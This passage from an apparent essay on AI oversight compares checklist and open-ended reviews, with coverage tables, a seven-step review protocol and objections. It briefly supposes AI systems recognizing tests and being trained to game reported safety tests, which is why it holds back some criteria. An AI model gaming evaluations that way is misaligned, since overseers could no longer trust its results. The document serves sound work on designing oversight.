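| 20% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 73.5% | 75% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 87% | 75% | 85% |

Two list reviews are best when coverage is above 70%, two open-ended reviews when it is below 40%, and one of each in between.

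These thresholds depend on which flaws the first review leaves. An open-ended review finds on-list and off-list flaws at the same rate, so the list covers the same share of the remaining flaws as before. Adding a list review is then worthwhile if the list covers more than 40% of flaws, the break-even point for a single review. If the first review uses the list instead, it removes mostly on-list flaws. For example, if the list covers half of 100 flaws, this review leaves 10 on-list and 35 off-list. The list then covers only 22% of the remaining flaws, so the second reviewer should search freely.

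The same reasoning applies to longer series of reviews. At 50% coverage, the overseer should do one list review and make all the others open-ended, however long the series is. At 90% coverage, the overseer should do up to three list reviews before starting any open-ended search. But the assumption that the reviews are independent becomes less plausible as their number grows.

Overseers usually don't know what share of the actual problems the list covers. In that case, the safest choice is one list review and one open-ended review, because together they find at most 10 percentage points less than the best option. Two list reviews can fall 24 points short if the list covers none of the actual problems, and two open-ended reviews can fall 21 points short if it covers all of them.

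### What changes the best division

The case for mixing depends on how much the list distracts reviewers. In the example, the list lowers detection of off-list flaws by 20 points. At 50% coverage, if the loss were under 10 points, two list reviews would find more flaws than one list review and one free search. The diagnosis experiment by Kämmer and colleagues is consistent with losses above or below 10 points, and software reviewers with narrow scenarios showed no detectable loss. An overseer should therefore measure the loss before relying on these thresholds.

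Real reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws, which favors giving one reviewer a list and letting the other search freely. In the extreme case, every reviewer finds the same flaws hardest, so a second review under the same instruction finds nothing new. A mixed pair still has the better instruction for each type of flaw, so it finds 80% of the on-list flaws and 50% of the off-list ones.

| Share found at 50% coverage | Independent reviewers | Complete overlap |
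|---|---|---|
| List twice | 73.5% | 55% |
| Open twice | 75% | 50% |
| One of each | 77.5% | 65% |

If overlap is complete, one checklist review and one free search is the best combination whenever the list covers some flaws but not all. Two runs of the same AI model probably fall between the two columns, since a second identical run helped somewhat in Sun and colleagues' code reviews.

False alarms can reverse the small advantage of pairing a list review with an open-ended one. Suppose a piece of work has ten flaws and the list covers five. One review of each kind finds an average of 7.75 flaws, compared with 7.35 for two list reviews. If an open-ended review raises three more false alarms than a list review, the mixed pair creates three extra checks for 0.4 extra flaws, or 7.5 checks per flaw. The mixed pair is then better only if missing a flaw is worse than making 7.5 needless checks.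 The list sharply reduced false alarms in the backtest experiment, but that experiment covered one model and one kind of work, so open-ended review may not always raise more of them.

Weighting flaws by harm can change the choice completely. The table uses the opening section's example, in which the list covered 90% of the flaws but only 30% of the harm.

| | List twice | Open twice | One of each |
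|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws found | 91.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Share of harm caught | 64.5% | 75% | 72.5% |

Two list reviews find the most flaws but do worst when results are measured by harm. An overseer who records only the number of flaws found would therefore choose the wrong division of effort, and the recorded results would look good.

### A protocol, step by step

The following protocol starts with one checklist review and one open-ended review, then adjusts how effort is divided between them as evidence accumulates. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have stronger support than others.

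1. Begin with an open-ended review. Tell the reviewer that flaws are likely and what the work is for, but do not show them the list. The reviewer writes down every finding. General instructions of this kind produced most of the improvement in the security experiment by Braz and colleagues. Putting this review before the list rests on inference, because the experiments on timing did not measure off-list findings separately.

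2. Run a separate review with the list. Have the reviewer judge one item at a time and cite evidence before giving a verdict. Experiments with AI judges support both instructions. The reviewer can add findings but cannot delete those from the open-ended review. This last rule is an inference from mammography, where readers may have dismissed suspicious areas because the software had not marked them.

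3. Give the two reviews to different people or different AI models. Strong AI judges made mostly different mistakes on rubric items, which is good evidence for using different models on the list. It is only an inference that different models will also miss different off-list flaws. Two models trained on similar data could have the same blind spots.

4. Pool the findings and check each one, without requiring the reviewers to agree. In the two-review example, accepting only findings that both reviewers made would cut detection of off-list flaws from 65% to 15%. Software inspection gives some direct support, since professional teams lost more defects in meetings than they gained.

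5. Keep some criteria away from the system under review and from anyone training it. The medical experiments provide direct evidence for this during training, because criteria the model had not trained on exposed damage that the training score concealed. For a finished system that may recognize a test, the benefit is an inference.

6. Plant some flaws that the list names and some that it does not, then count misses separately. Experimenters use seeded flaws to compare reviewers, and using them in routine oversight is an extension of that practice. Remove them before anyone relies on the work.

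7. Add confirmed off-list findings to the list. Describe the general type of flaw, because an item that fits only one past case will rarely help again. Companies that sign the EU Code already have to consider incidents when they list risks. No experiment has followed a list as it grew, so this step rests on inference. Items that stop finding anything may need to make room for new ones.

The overseer can then use the seeded flaws to recalculate how to divide effort. Suppose reviewers with the list find 80% of the seeded on-list flaws and 45% of the off-list ones, while open-ended reviewers find 50% of both. The list reduces off-list detection by only 5 points, so at 50% coverage the overseer should favor two list reviews if the reviewers make largely independent mistakes. If an open-ended review by a different model finds many flaws that both list reviews missed, the mistakes are not independent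 enough or the list covers too little, and one review of each kind is better.

When step 7 adds a flaw or criterion to the list, steps 5 and 6 can no longer use it to test what the list leaves out. Overseers therefore need a steady supply of new flaws and criteria.

### Objections

Open-ended reviewers may go through a huge amount of material without finding anything, and seeding and checking also take resources. But the protocol need not increase the number of reviews, because an open-ended review can replace a second list review. AI can also do much of the reading, as Anthropic's search shows. People's time is scarcer, so it makes sense to spend it on systems that could do the most harm and on findings that AI cannot check.

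Sending only flagged material to the more careful reviewer saves money, but it makes the whole process depend on the first scan's list. An overseer can reduce this dependence by also sending a small random share of unflagged material for open-ended review. This would reveal common problems that the first scan misses, though it would seldom catch rare ones.

Open-ended reviewers also disagree with one another, which makes it hard to compare systems or tell whether one has improved. They disagree partly because they find different real flaws. If two reviewers independently find half the flaws each, only a third of their combined findings match. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the reviewing was bad, but it can also come from false alarms, and the only way to tell the difference is to check the findings.

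Consistency still matters when a regulator must treat companies equally. Companies need to know in advance the standards they must meet, and a reviewer's unexpected objection is a poor basis for an automatic penalty. Overseers can use the fixed list for comparisons and pass-or-fail decisions, and treat an open-ended finding as a reason to investigate. A severe finding may justify delaying a release during the investigation. The EU Code makes a similar distinction. It requires measurable risk levels for the four named risks but allows other criteria for additional risks when such levels are unsuitable.

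The hardest objection is that some open-ended findings are difficult to verify. A reviewer can demonstrate a software bug with an input that triggers it, and anyone with the survey data could check the answer that Anthropic had miscounted. METR's complaint about a missing danger is harder to test because it depends on an argument about what AI might do. An overseer who accepts only easily proven findings will neglect dangers of this kind.

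One reply is to treat such a finding as a hypothesis. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' structured safety claims and more on generating hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them. Cotra's reason is that the current claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly and leave out some important questions. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the tests that companies report.

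Cotra also recommends that investigators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence makes an open-ended finding easier to challenge and lets others look for flaws that both the company and the investigator missed. Investigators may have to withhold confidential material, such as a transcript that reveals a security weakness. A second investigator with access to the same material could then check the finding.

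Publication can also make withheld criteria less useful, because a company could train its models to satisfy anything an investigator reveals. Investigators can publish the evidence for a finding and then replace the test that produced it, so that others can scrutinize the finding but future evaluations don't rely on a test developers have seen.
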